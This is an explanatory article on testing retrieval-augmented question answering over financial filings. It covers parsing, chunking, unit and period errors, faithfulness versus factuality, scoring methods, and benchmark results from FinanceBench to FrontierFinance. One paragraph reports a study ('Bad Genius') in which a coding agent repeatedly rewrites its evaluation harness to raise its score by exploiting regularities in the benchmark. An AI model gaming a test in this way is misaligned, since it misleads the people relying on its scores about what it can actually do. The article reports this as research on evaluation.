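# Testing retrieval-augmented question answering in finance for accuracy, hallucination, completeness and refusal

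## What happens when a system answers a financial question from documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the text that the search found. Banks, analysts and software firms use RAG on company reports, product documents and regulations. A language model working from its training alone would often be out of date on these subjects and would give readers no source to check. RAG can still produce wrong answers, because the search can miss the relevant page or the model can take a number from the wrong column of the right page. Anyone relying on such a system therefore needs a way to score its answers.

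### From documents to an answer

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and notices of single events (8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 10-K covers results, operations, risk factors and management's own discussion of the year, and is typically 100 to 300 pages long, according to *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026). Inside a bank, questions more often concern the fees in a product sheet, the conditions of an insurance policy or a reporting rule that the regulator has just amended. Research on both kinds of material relies on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) covers US filings with 10,231 questions about 40 listed companies, each with an answer and the evidence for it. *OmniEval* (Wang, Tan and colleagues,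 2025), first released in 2024, covers Chinese financial documents and combines 16 topics, from retail banking to anti-money-laundering rules, with five kinds of question.

A RAG system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. The documents usually arrive as PDF files, which store characters and their positions on the page but not which characters form a table row. A program called a parser has to infer rows, columns and headings from those positions (El Bachyr, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering*). Next the system cuts the text into passages, or chunks. Some models can now read a whole 10-K at once, but thousands of filings do not fit, long inputs cost more, and irrelevant text makes the relevant part harder for the model to use. El Bachyr and colleagues capped passages at 512 tokens (a token is a word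 or part of a word). By default, each passage repeated the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a cut would not split a key statement.

To make the passages searchable, an embedding model then turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model turns the user's question into a vector q. The system ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between q and each passage's vector p, (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), and keeps the best few, often five. Keyword search, the older alternative, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

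*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that combines both kinds of search. It splits each filing at its official headings, such as "Item 1A, Risk Factors", and then into passages of about 220 words. When a user asks a question, the prototype narrows the search to the right company, its latest filing and the right section, then runs both searches and merges the rankings. Small details can break this process. Every heading in a 10-K occurs twice, once in the table of contents and once in the body, and the team's first version took the wrong one for NVIDIA's risk factors. It extracted only 40 characters, compared with 114,916 after the team corrected it.

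In the last step, the system puts the question and the retrieved passages (the pieces of text that the search step returns for that question) into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer. In FinVeriQA, the prompt also tells the model to use only the facts supplied, cite them, copy numbers exactly, write at most six sentences and give no investment advice. Such instructions help, but nothing in the method enforces them. Models learn a good deal about large companies in training, some of it out of date, and this information can end up in the answer alongside facts from the passages.

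### Why financial documents are hard

Much of what analysts want sits in tables, and a table row means little on its own. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, studied this problem in the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where table rows made up 86.8% of the lines. The unit of a figure appeared in a header a median of 13 lines above it, and could be lakh (hundreds of thousands of rupees) or crore (tens of millions), a hundredfold difference. When they cut the text into passages of 800 characters, 67.4% of the passages with numbers contained no unit. A better splitter, which copied the governing header into each passage, reduced this to 0.3% at 2,000 characters. It helped much less with the fiscal year, which was missing from 27% to 30% of the numeric passages at every size tested, because the accounts print the year once for a table that runs over many pages.

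Government accounts are an extreme case, and the three researchers were arguing for their own search method, but the same mechanism applies to a 10-K, where "in millions" appears at the top of a statement, far above the figures. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) documents the resulting errors in company filings. Ten small open models, given three pages, answered questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and each answer had to include a word-for-word quote containing the number. Still, 944 answers gave a wrong figure with a genuine quote. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% came from another period or column of the right line. Asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025, one model quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, but returned −2,874 instead of 3,145 (both in millions of dollars). Larger models presumably make such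 errors less often, but the errors are no easier to spot when they do.

The year in a question can also cause errors. A company's fiscal year may differ from the calendar year. Apple's fiscal 2020 ended on September 26, 2020, so the autumn of that year belongs to fiscal 2021. Published figures can also change in later reports. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) describes how Apple's "other" line under financing cash flows for fiscal 2020 shows an outflow of $126 million in one annual report and an inflow of $754 million in the next, because Apple had meanwhile added $880 million of proceeds from issuing stock to that line. Such changes are common. Of 200 companies that Martin drew at random, 194 had at some point merged, split or otherwise reshaped the lines of a financial statement. A search may find both Apple figures, each correct when filed, so whoever builds a test has to choose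 one as the reference answer, the answer that the test treats as correct.

Many answers appear in no document and have to be computed. Islam and colleagues sorted 8,908 of their questions by type and found that 66% needed numerical reasoning, such as calculating PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization as a percentage of its 2021 revenue. The search has to find every input for such a calculation. Tamang and colleagues asked for the difference between two Gujarat figures that stand 47 lines apart, and in a pilot run a tuned vector search never returned both together. The model correctly responded that it could not answer. Arithmetic is now a smaller problem than finding the inputs. On 100 financial calculations that Rajpurohit and colleagues set, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, got 29% right, while GPT-5 got 49 of the 50 it tried. A system can also use ordinary code for the arithmetic,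 but choosing the right inputs is harder to hand off.

Some of these problems come from working with documents rather than from finance, and one response is to skip the documents. Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, had language models query a commercial data vendor directly, with no PDFs to parse. An automatic score for how relevant the fetched material was to the question averaged 72.5% on questions about financial figures and 20.5% on the rest, many of which depend on information found only in the filing. The approach broke down on qualitative questions even though the vendor's data included transcripts of earnings calls, and Mansouri and colleagues would leave those questions to document search.

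### True, and supported by the passages

It helps to break an answer into claims, meaning statements that can be checked separately, and to check whether each claim is true and whether the retrieved passages support it. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls the first property factuality and the second faithfulness, and points out that a claim can have either without the other. The faithfulness of a whole answer is the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support, whether or not those claims are true.

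The distinction between support and truth matters in practice because support is much easier to check. A program can compare an answer with the retrieved passages, whereas checking truth requires a source beyond them. FinVeriQA used code to check that every number in an answer matched the system's computed notes and that every citation existed. In a live trial, someone asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, and the system gave an answer about AMD that passed the check. The prototype was still reading a sample file of AMD figures, and the check could not detect the error because the numbers matched the notes.

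Rajpurohit and colleagues then reproduced the problem in a controlled test. For 60 questions on filings, they changed the key figure in each supporting passage by 18% to 27% and had Mistral-7B answer from the altered text. Checking the answers against the altered passages flagged 35% of them, while checking against the originals flagged 77%. The 77% is an upper limit, because a live system seldom has a known-good original to check against, and the small model was right only half the time even on unaltered passages. Still, there is little doubt that a check using the same text as the answering model is affected by any errors in that text.

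A passage can contain the same number as an answer without supporting that answer. The line that the model quoted for Bank of America contains −2,874, but it does not support −2,874 as the answer for the period in question. A checker that only looks for the figure in the passage will accept the answer.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Some apply the word to any statement that the retrieved passages do not support. Fadeeva and colleagues reserve it for false claims, arguing that a correct statement is not a hallucination just because the search found no evidence for it.

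### A worked example

In an invented example, a food company had revenue of $480 million in fiscal 2025, up from $400 million in fiscal 2024. An analyst asks how the company did in fiscal 2025 and why. A full answer has six points: revenue of $480 million, growth of 20%, price increases, a new factory, a currency loss, and an operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of 11%.

The search finds both revenue figures and an outdated press release that gives the operating margin as 12%. It finds nothing on prices, the factory or the currency loss. The system's answer makes five claims: revenue grew 20%, it reached $480 million, price increases contributed to the growth, a new factory also contributed, and the operating margin was 12%.

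| Claim in the answer | True? | Supported by the retrieved passages? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $480 million | Yes | Yes |
| Growth of 20% | Yes | Yes: (480 − 400) / 400 |
| Price increases | Yes | No |
| A new factory | Yes | No |
| Operating margin of 12% | No, it was 11% | Yes, by the outdated release |

The 20% is supported because the two revenue figures imply it, even though no passage states it. The price increases and the factory are not from the passages. They may reflect something in the model's training data, or only the fact that food companies often grow by raising prices, and nobody can tell which from the answer. The margin is the dangerous claim, because an analyst who checked its source would find 12% in the press release, trust it, and calculate operating profit as $57.6 million when it was $52.8 million. The answer contains no claim that is both false and unsupported,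 such as a made-up dividend, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that a model has hallucinated.

Testers score four things in an answer like this one. Accuracy is its agreement with the reference answer. Hallucination is made-up content, and a hallucination rate is the share of claims or answers that a study counts as made up. Studies define this differently, and the definition determines whether the factory or the 12% margin counts as a hallucination here. Completeness is how much of the expected content the answer includes, so the missing currency loss lowers it. Refusal is a reply that declines to answer, usually for lack of evidence. A system can get this wrong by declining when the passages contain the answer (a false refusal) or by answering when they do not (a false acceptance). The system's explanation of the company's growth was a false acceptance because the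 passages did not give the causes, even though the explanation happened to be right.

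## How is accuracy scored, and how accurate are current systems?

Published accuracy scores for financial question answering range from below 30% to above 90%, partly because studies differ in how hard the questions are, how much help each system gets, and how answers are scored. Testers compare answers with a reference answer in four main ways: a person reads the answer, a program counts shared words, a program compares numbers, or another language model grades it.

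### Three labels, assigned by people

Islam and colleagues used human readers to score answers to FinanceBench questions. In November 2023 they ran four models in 16 configurations on 150 of the questions. Each configuration combined a model, a way of giving it documents and an order for the parts of the prompt. A member of the research team labeled each of the 2,400 answers as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. The team discussed difficult cases and spot-checked answers from every configuration.

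The labeling rules were fairly generous. Readers accepted answers with very small rounding errors, and answers given in billions when the question specified millions, as long as the amount was right. They also accepted defensible answers that differed from the reference, mostly on judgments such as whether a company is capital-intensive. But they marked an answer incorrect if it reached the right result through a calculation that contradicted the evidence. They counted a response as a failure to answer when the model explicitly said it lacked the information.

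In the study's headline result, GPT-4-Turbo, then a new OpenAI model, searched a single store that held all 360 filings. It answered 29 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declined 101, so it failed or refused on 81% of the questions. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also got 29 right with the same store, but it gave 104 wrong answers and declined only 17 times. Plain accuracy is 19% for both, but among the questions they did answer, GPT-4-Turbo was right 59% of the time and Llama 2 only 22%, a difference that would matter to an analyst.

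The 81% figure is for 2023 models with basic search. Even then, GPT-4-Turbo got 79% right when its prompt contained the filing itself. Across the eight configurations the study reports in detail, readers marked 569 of 1,200 answers correct, 307 incorrect and 324 as failures to answer.

The choice of the 150 questions also affects the score. Islam and colleagues took 50 from each of three groups: standard questions that apply to most companies, questions analysts wrote for one company, and questions a program generated from extracted figures. The generated questions make up 78% of the full benchmark but only a third of the sample. Most configurations did worst on these questions, so they would probably have scored lower on the full benchmark.

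### Word overlap

Reading 2,400 answers by hand takes a lot of work, and a program can count shared words for almost nothing. The F1 score combines two shares. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

ROUGE-L uses the same formula but replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

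In the invented food company example, the reference answer is "Revenue rose 20 percent to 480 million dollars", which has eight words. The answer "Revenue fell 20 percent to 480 million dollars" is wrong, but it shares seven of those words in the same order and scores 0.88 on both measures. The answer "Sales grew by a fifth to 480 million" is right but scores 0.38. A correct answer can also score low because it is long. If it has 40 words and contains the whole reference, its recall is perfect but its precision is only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

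The same thing happens in real tests. Wang and colleagues scored OmniEval answers by word overlap and also with a model grader, a language model that scores another system's answers. On their auto-generated set, whose questions and answers GPT-4 wrote from source documents, they ran the DeepSeek-v2 model with and without retrieved passages:

| Score for DeepSeek-v2 | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
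|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.371 | 0.330 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.186 | 0.228 |
| Accuracy, by model grader | 0.359 | 0.410 |
| Numerical accuracy, by model grader | 0.112 | 0.318 |

F1 alone would suggest that search made the system worse, but the grader found almost three times as many correct calculations with search. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same pattern. Its F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.256, while its graded accuracy rose from 0.379 to 0.433. This is probably because the models worded their answers differently, or wrote longer ones, once they had documents to draw on.

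ROUGE-L moved in the right direction for DeepSeek-v2, but it is misleading for comparing models. With retrieval, the grader gave Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B almost the same accuracy scores, 0.440 and 0.433, and scored Qwen higher for numbers. Yet Llama's ROUGE-L was 0.324 and Qwen's only 0.178. Word overlap works better when the right answer is a short phrase to copy from the document, and some older benchmarks still use it for such questions.

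### Number matching

When an answer is a single figure, a program can compare it with the reference answer. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) uses a common version of this method called execution accuracy. The system usually writes a short Python program for the calculation, which a computer then runs. The answer counts as correct if the result is within 1% of the reference.

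A fixed percentage tolerance suits some figures better than others. If an operating margin is 11.4% and the system answers "about 11%", the answer is off by 3.5% and fails, although many analysts would accept the rounding. If a company's revenue is $400 billion, the same tolerance allows an error of $4 billion, so a system could report a slightly different line of the income statement instead of total revenue and still pass. Tying the tolerance to the number of digits in the reference would handle both cases better.

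The scoring program needs rules for units and signs. "$0.48 billion", "480" in a table headed "in millions" and "480,000" in a table headed "in thousands" are the same amount, so the program has to convert them to one scale before comparing them. If it skips the conversion, it rejects correct answers, and if it ignores scale altogether, it accepts $480 thousand for $480 million. Wrong scales and units were the most common fault among the wrong figures that Nandula collected from small models. Signs vary too, since an outflow of $126 million can appear as −126, as (126) or as 126 next to the word "outflow". Islam and colleagues avoided some of these problems by stating the unit in many questions, such as "Answer in USD millions".

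A matching number also gives little information about how the system calculated it, so some tests add program accuracy, which checks whether the calculation steps match the reference steps. This measure is strict because it marks a valid calculation as wrong if it reaches the right number by different steps.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, Shu and colleagues reached an execution accuracy of 76.81% on FinQA, a 2021 benchmark of 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. They reached 74.96% on TAT-QA, which mixes tables and text, and 78.46% on ConvFinQA, where a conversation counts as correct only if the system gets every turn right. Arithmetic errors were the largest group in the basic system, and running the arithmetic as code removed 88% of them. Extracting the wrong data from the documents then became the most common error, accounting for 29.6% of those remaining.

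Comparing these scores with older ones on the same benchmarks is risky. FinQANet, the system that came with FinQA, scored 61.24%, but it was given the right passages, while Shu and colleagues' system had to find them among 52,847. They also found that published results used many different language models, so they rebuilt most of the rival methods and ran them all on DeepSeek-V3. This makes the comparison fairer, although researchers who rebuild rival methods may tune their own system more carefully.

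### Grading by another model

A model grader can match "sales grew by a fifth" with "revenue rose 20 percent". Its prompt normally contains the question, the reference answer, the system's answer and scoring instructions. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to score each answer's accuracy as 1 (poor), 2 (average) or 3 (good), then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A set of purely average answers would score around 0.5 on this scale, so a graded accuracy of 0.410 does not mean that 41% of the answers were right.

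OmniEval's grader scores numerical accuracy as 1 for a correct calculation and 0 for a wrong one, and leaves out answers without numbers. In one test question, a customer invests 100,000 yuan for two years at a minimum return of 4.5% a year and asks what return to expect. The reference answer is 9,000 yuan. Llama 3 used the right rate and formula but started from 10,000 yuan and answered 900, so it scores 0 even though its wording resembles that of a correct answer. The grader matched human labels in 74.4% of the cases that Wang and colleagues held back for checking, so small differences between its scores may mean little.

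Graders are more reliable on narrow questions than on broad ones, so newer tests split the reference answer into points. For *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) had GPT-4o extract the key points of each expert answer, then reviewed the points by hand. The grader checks separately whether the system's answer contains each point, and also checks whether anything in it contradicts the expert's answer. An answer must pass every check to count as correct. The contradiction check matters in finance because an answer can include every expected figure and still draw the opposite conclusion.

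### The open FinanceBench questions in 2026

Researchers still use the 150 test questions that Islam and colleagues published. A recent result comes from Microsoft's *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which lets the model control the search, whereas ordinary RAG searches only once. The model can run up to five searches at once, look for a phrase inside one document, open a document at a chosen line and summarize its notes when they grow too long. It repeats these steps until it is ready to answer, up to a default limit of 15 rounds. A model that chooses its own steps is called an agent, and the software around it, including its tools and instructions, is called the harness.

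| Test | Model and set-up | Grader | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, one search over 360 filings | People | 19% |
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, given the evidence pages | People | 85% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Traditional RAG | Model, plus manual review | 24.24% |
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-5-mini as an agent, 84 filings | Model, plus manual review | 92.00% |
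| Suresh and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent, 84 filings | Model, plus manual review | 91.78% |
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, given the evidence pages | Model, plus manual review | 94.00% |

The two GPT-5-mini rows can be compared most directly because the model, questions and grading are the same. They correspond to 138 and 141 correct answers, so the agent got only three fewer questions right when it had to find the evidence itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91.78% is effectively the same as the lower of these two scores. No whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives exactly 91.78%, or the 24.24% for traditional RAG, so these figures may be averages over several runs or cover slightly fewer questions. The nearly fourfold gap between traditional RAG and the agent is therefore only a rough guide to what the agent's tools add.

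Comparisons between 2023 and 2026 are less exact. The closest is between the rows with the evidence pages, because they involve no search. Accuracy there rose from 85% to 94%, though the graders differed. The rise from 19% to 92% reflects a better model, a different search method, a collection less than a quarter of the size and a different grader, and we cannot tell from these two figures how much each change contributed. Systems have almost certainly improved enormously on these questions. The improvement also took more tokens, with the agent using about 115,000 per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search.

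Scores now exceed 90%, so the 150 questions no longer separate good systems well. Islam and colleagues acknowledged that some of their reference answers are contestable, so part of the remaining 6% to 8% may come from the test itself. The questions and filings have also been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about fixed finance benchmarks in general. They think recent models have largely saturated tests that ask for a figure from a filing.

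Developers can also fit a harness to a test, sometimes unintentionally. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a harness to raise its score. In one benchmark on US Treasury bulletins, a table directly follows 95.2% of unit statements, so a harness can gain points by always looking for the unit just above the table. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark does not reveal the problem, because they use the same documents. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, changing only the format of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output shrank one optimized harness's gain over its starting version from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. Suresh and colleagues drew their design choices from trial deployments, so fitting to the test is less of a concern for their result than for a system that its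 developers tuned on the 150 questions.

### Harder tests

Most FinanceBench questions can be answered from one filing, and many from one page. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 7,500 questions on US filings. A third ask about a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Three model graders (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) sort each answer into correct, partial, incorrect or failure, and their verdicts are combined with more weight given to some graders than to others. Only a fully accurate and complete answer counts as correct.

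Even when the models received the right passages, the best scores were 57.48% on single passages, 43.64% on comparisons between companies and 43.52% on changes over time. Human experts scored 92.40%, 82.68% and 85.88%, which suggests that most of the questions have clear answers. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, scored highest on single passages but only 3.32% on comparisons. GPT-5 with web search scored highest on the other two groups. When the systems had to find the passages themselves, none exceeded 27% in any group. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

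The low figures are also partly due to the strict definition of a correct answer. On single passages, GPT-5 with web search gave 1,074 correct, 1,036 partial and 384 incorrect answers, plus 6 failures, for an accuracy of 43%. Half credit for partial answers would have raised this to 64%.

Finance professionals wrote the 537 questions in the Finance Agent Benchmark. The model has to research them with web search, a search of the SEC's filing database and tools for reading web pages, rather than answer from a fixed set of passages. The questions fall into nine categories, from looking up a quarter's revenue to calculating how much a company could spend on acquisitions. In the original test, Bigeard and colleagues reported accuracy in two ways. Naive accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Class-balanced accuracy is the average of its nine category scores, so each of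 the 34 market-analysis questions counts three times as much as each of the 102 simple numerical lookups.

OpenAI's o3 led on class-balanced accuracy with 46.8%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode with 45.9%, but Claude led on naive accuracy by 52.0% to 51.4%. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error of about 2 points, so the two models were effectively tied. An expert took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66 per question, compared with 3.1 minutes and $3.79 for o3. The o3 figures understate the cost of using the model because they leave out the cost of checking its answers, which are wrong about half the time.

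Scores rose quickly after that. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, a later version of the company's benchmark, with 64.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 63.33%. On the newer *Finance Agent v2*, as of June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 56.31% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.92%. These figures include partial credit. When only perfect answers count, every model scores below 46%.

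The drop from 64% to 58% therefore does not mean that models got worse. If version 1.1 kept the original rule that an answer must pass every check, it is fairer to compare 64% with a score below 46%, which makes the new test much harder than it appears from the headline figures. The scores of 46.8% in 2025 and "below 46%" in 2026 also don't show that progress stalled, because they come from different tests.

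Separate scores on financial questions are harder to find for the newest models. Vals AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 67.66% on its general index, seventh of 40 models, but that index combines finance with coding and does not measure the accuracy of answers from filings. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 73.19% on Vals AI's *CorpFin leaderboard*, a narrower, now archived test of questions about long credit agreements. The top twelve models on that test scored within about five points of each other.

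FrontierFinance, which Samaya AI released in August 2026, scores each answer against a list of criteria instead of a single correct answer. Its 220 questions cover work such as screening companies, following earnings and analyzing an industry. Finance experts wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for them, about 52 per question. Three model graders (GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) judge each criterion by majority vote. A system's score on a question is the share of criteria its answer meets, and its overall score is the plain average over the 220 questions, so a question with 300 criteria counts as much as one with seven. A score of 50% means that answers meet half of their criteria on average, not that half the answers are right.

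Zhang and colleagues also placed their questions and those of three other benchmarks on one difficulty scale by having models judge which of two questions would take an analyst more work. Every FinanceBench question fell into the easiest third of the FrontierFinance scale. An easy question is how many employees US Steel has. A hard one requires the system to identify a partner Nike had announced, then work out that partner's revenue exposure from several companies' filings.

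Samaya's own system scored highest, with 56.0%. Among publicly available models, Claude Fable 5 reached 49.2%, GPT 5.6 Sol 46.8% and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 46.4%, all using the Finance Agent v2 harness. Samaya's developers may have had practice material from the same source, because the company wrote more than 4,500 questions, published 220 and kept the rest for internal development and future releases. Its system also uses the company's own models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lead comes from the harness.

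The experiments that kept the model fixed are better evidence on that point. GPT 5.5 scored 20.7% with only its built-in web search and 43.5% with the six financial research tools of the Finance Agent harness. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 33.0% to 45.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.5%. The tools can thus matter more than the choice between two leading models, though not every model benefits from them. No system did well on the most open-ended work, where the best scores were 33% on finding companies that meet a set of conditions and 39% on questions about industries and the wider economy.

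## How can a test tell a search failure from a writing failure?

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. System A's search finds the evidence for only 60 questions, and its model answers all 60 correctly. System B's search finds the evidence for all 100, but its model misreads it 40 times. System A needs a better search, while System B needs a better model or clearer instructions.

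Real systems are messier, because a model sometimes answers correctly without the evidence. If the search finds the evidence for a share s of the questions, and the model is right on a share a of those and a share b of the others, then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Many combinations of s, a and b produce the same accuracy. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure the search directly or change one step while holding the other fixed.

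Wang and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure from OmniEval. One question asked how many intellectual property rights CICA Security had newly acquired in a 5G security technology. The answer was 73, the sum of 15 patents and 58 software copyrights. The search missed the document, and Qwen2.5-72B replied that its text did not mention the number. In the interest question from the previous section, the search found the right document, but Llama 3 started from the wrong amount.

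The replies give a clue to the cause here, because a refusal often follows a failed search. But a less cautious model might have guessed a number for CICA Security, which would have looked like a miscalculation. OmniEval's numerical accuracy score would probably not count the CICA Security failure, because it leaves out answers without numbers.

### Scoring the search on its own

Ranking scores measure how high the search places the documents a question needs. A tester has to mark these documents in advance. The reciprocal rank of a question is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if the search returns none. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all questions.

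Average precision also counts the other relevant results. At each position that holds a relevant result, the tester works out what share of the results so far are relevant, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of relevant documents that exist. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average over all questions. In an invented example, a search returns five results for each of three questions:

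| Question | Relevant documents | Positions in the results | Reciprocal rank | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Two | 2 and 5 | 1/2 = 0.50 | (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45 |
| 3 | One | Not found | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | | MRR = 0.50 | MAP = 0.48 |

MAP is more useful than MRR for questions that need a calculation. If a question is about revenue growth, and the search ranks this year's revenue first but never returns last year's, the reciprocal rank is a perfect 1 while average precision is 0.5.

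Wang and colleagues compared four embedding models. Each search returned five documents, and the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all the answers. On the auto-generated set, the results were:

| Embedding model | MRR | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Numerical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-zh | 0.347 | 0.079 | 0.391 | 0.284 |
| BGE-large-zh | 0.387 | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.312 |
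| BGE-M3 | 0.406 | 0.063 | 0.409 | 0.306 |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 0.449 | 0.047 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

The hallucination score counts wrong answers that the retrieved documents do not support. It fell by about 40% between the weakest and the strongest search, but accuracy rose only from 0.391 to 0.433. Because the writing model stayed the same, these differences must come from the search. That model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an accuracy of 0.379 with no documents, so the weakest search added almost nothing.

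A better ranking does not guarantee better answers. In the two middle rows, BGE-M3 had a higher MRR than BGE-large-zh but did slightly worse on hallucination and numerical accuracy, though the differences are small enough to be grader error.

An MRR of 0.449 means that the search returned a marked document for at least 44.9% of the questions, but the share could be much higher if many of those documents ranked second or third. The score can also understate how well the search works, because it treats as relevant only the source documents from which GPT-4 wrote each question. A search that finds the same fact elsewhere gets no credit, which matters in finance because companies repeat figures from one report to the next.

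Some tests don't mark which documents contain the answer. Mansouri and colleagues, whose system queries a data vendor, had GPT-4o mini grade how relevant the fetched material was to each question, then split the answers by grade. On 990 questions about company financials, accuracy was 69.7% overall and 73.8% on the 668 questions with highly relevant material. That works out to about 61% on the other 322, which is surprisingly high if the search failed on them.

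The model probably did not know the answers from training, because it declined to answer without its tools in trials on smaller subsets. Grading errors are a more likely explanation. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and also graded relevance and accuracy, so it may have marked useful material as irrelevant or accepted wrong answers.

### Changing how much the system has to find

A tester can also keep the questions and the model fixed and make the search progressively easier. Islam and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo on their 150 FinanceBench questions, in five settings:

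- **Closed book:** the model gets only the question.
- **Shared store:** the search covers all 360 filings.
- **Single store:** each filing has its own store, so the search covers only the right one.
- **Long context:** the prompt contains the filing itself, cut off at 95,000 to 100,000 tokens if it is too long.
- **Oracle:** the prompt contains the pages with the evidence, so the search cannot fail.

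| Setting | Correct | Incorrect | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 14 (9%) | 5 (3%) | 131 (87%) |
| Shared store | 29 (19%) | 20 (13%) | 101 (67%) |
| Single store | 75 (50%) | 17 (11%) | 58 (39%) |
| Long context | 118 (79%) | 26 (17%) | 6 (4%) |
| Oracle | 128 (85%) | 22 (15%) | 0 (0%) |

The published table gives 126 closed-book refusals, but its row and column totals both require 131.

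With the shared store, GPT-4-Turbo failed on 121 questions. Limiting the search to the right filing added 46 correct answers, putting the whole filing in the prompt added another 43, and cutting it down to the evidence pages added 10 more. By this count, about 99 of the 121 failures were in finding the evidence and 22 were in writing the answer. The split is approximate because these are net changes, and the model may have got some questions right in one setting and wrong in another. Some of the 22 may also reflect contestable reference answers.

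Refusals can also point to a search failure. GPT-4-Turbo refused most of the questions it failed with the shared store but refused none in the oracle setting. Refusals are a much weaker clue with a model such as Llama 2, which mostly gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

A model can answer wrongly even when the evidence is in its prompt. In the long-context setting, GPT-4-Turbo answered 78% to 79% of questions correctly when the filing came before the question, but only 25% when the question came first. Anthropic's Claude 2 dropped from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the question over thousands of tokens of filing. In the oracle setting, where the text was much shorter, GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first, at 89% compared with 85%. A tester who tried only the question-first order might have blamed the length of the filings for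 errors caused largely by the order of the prompt.

Newer systems seem to get far fewer answers wrong because of search. The gap was only three answers for the GPT-5-mini agent from the previous section, which searched a smaller collection.

### Finding the filing, the page and the passage

Half of GPT-4-Turbo's answers were still wrong or missing when the search covered only the right filing, so something was going wrong inside the document. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, studied this on the same 150 questions. They cut the filings into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens, kept the best five for each question, and scored the search at three levels:

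- **Document recall** is the share of questions for which at least one of the five passages comes from the right filing.
- **Page recall** is the share of a question's evidence pages that the five passages come from, averaged over the questions.
- **Passage overlap** is the highest ROUGE-L score between any of the five passages and the evidence text that human annotators had marked.

They then ran the search on the right filing alone, and again on the right pages alone, to estimate how well it could do if the earlier steps were perfect. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the answers. On the 50 questions that ask for a financial metric, an answer counted as correct if any number in it was within about 3% of any number in the reference answer.

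| Search | Document recall | Page recall | Passage overlap | Correct numbers, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.12 | not reported |
| Vector search | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.35 | not reported |
| Best untrained combination | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Trained page scorer | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 15 |
| Right filing only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 13 |
| Right pages only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 17 |

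In the best untrained combination, a model writes four imaginary passages that might answer the question, the system searches for text similar to their average, and another model reorders the top 20 results. This found the right filing for 93% of the questions but only 46% of the evidence pages. Even when it searched only the right filing, it missed 40% of the evidence pages. A team that tracked only document recall would therefore overestimate how well its search finds evidence.

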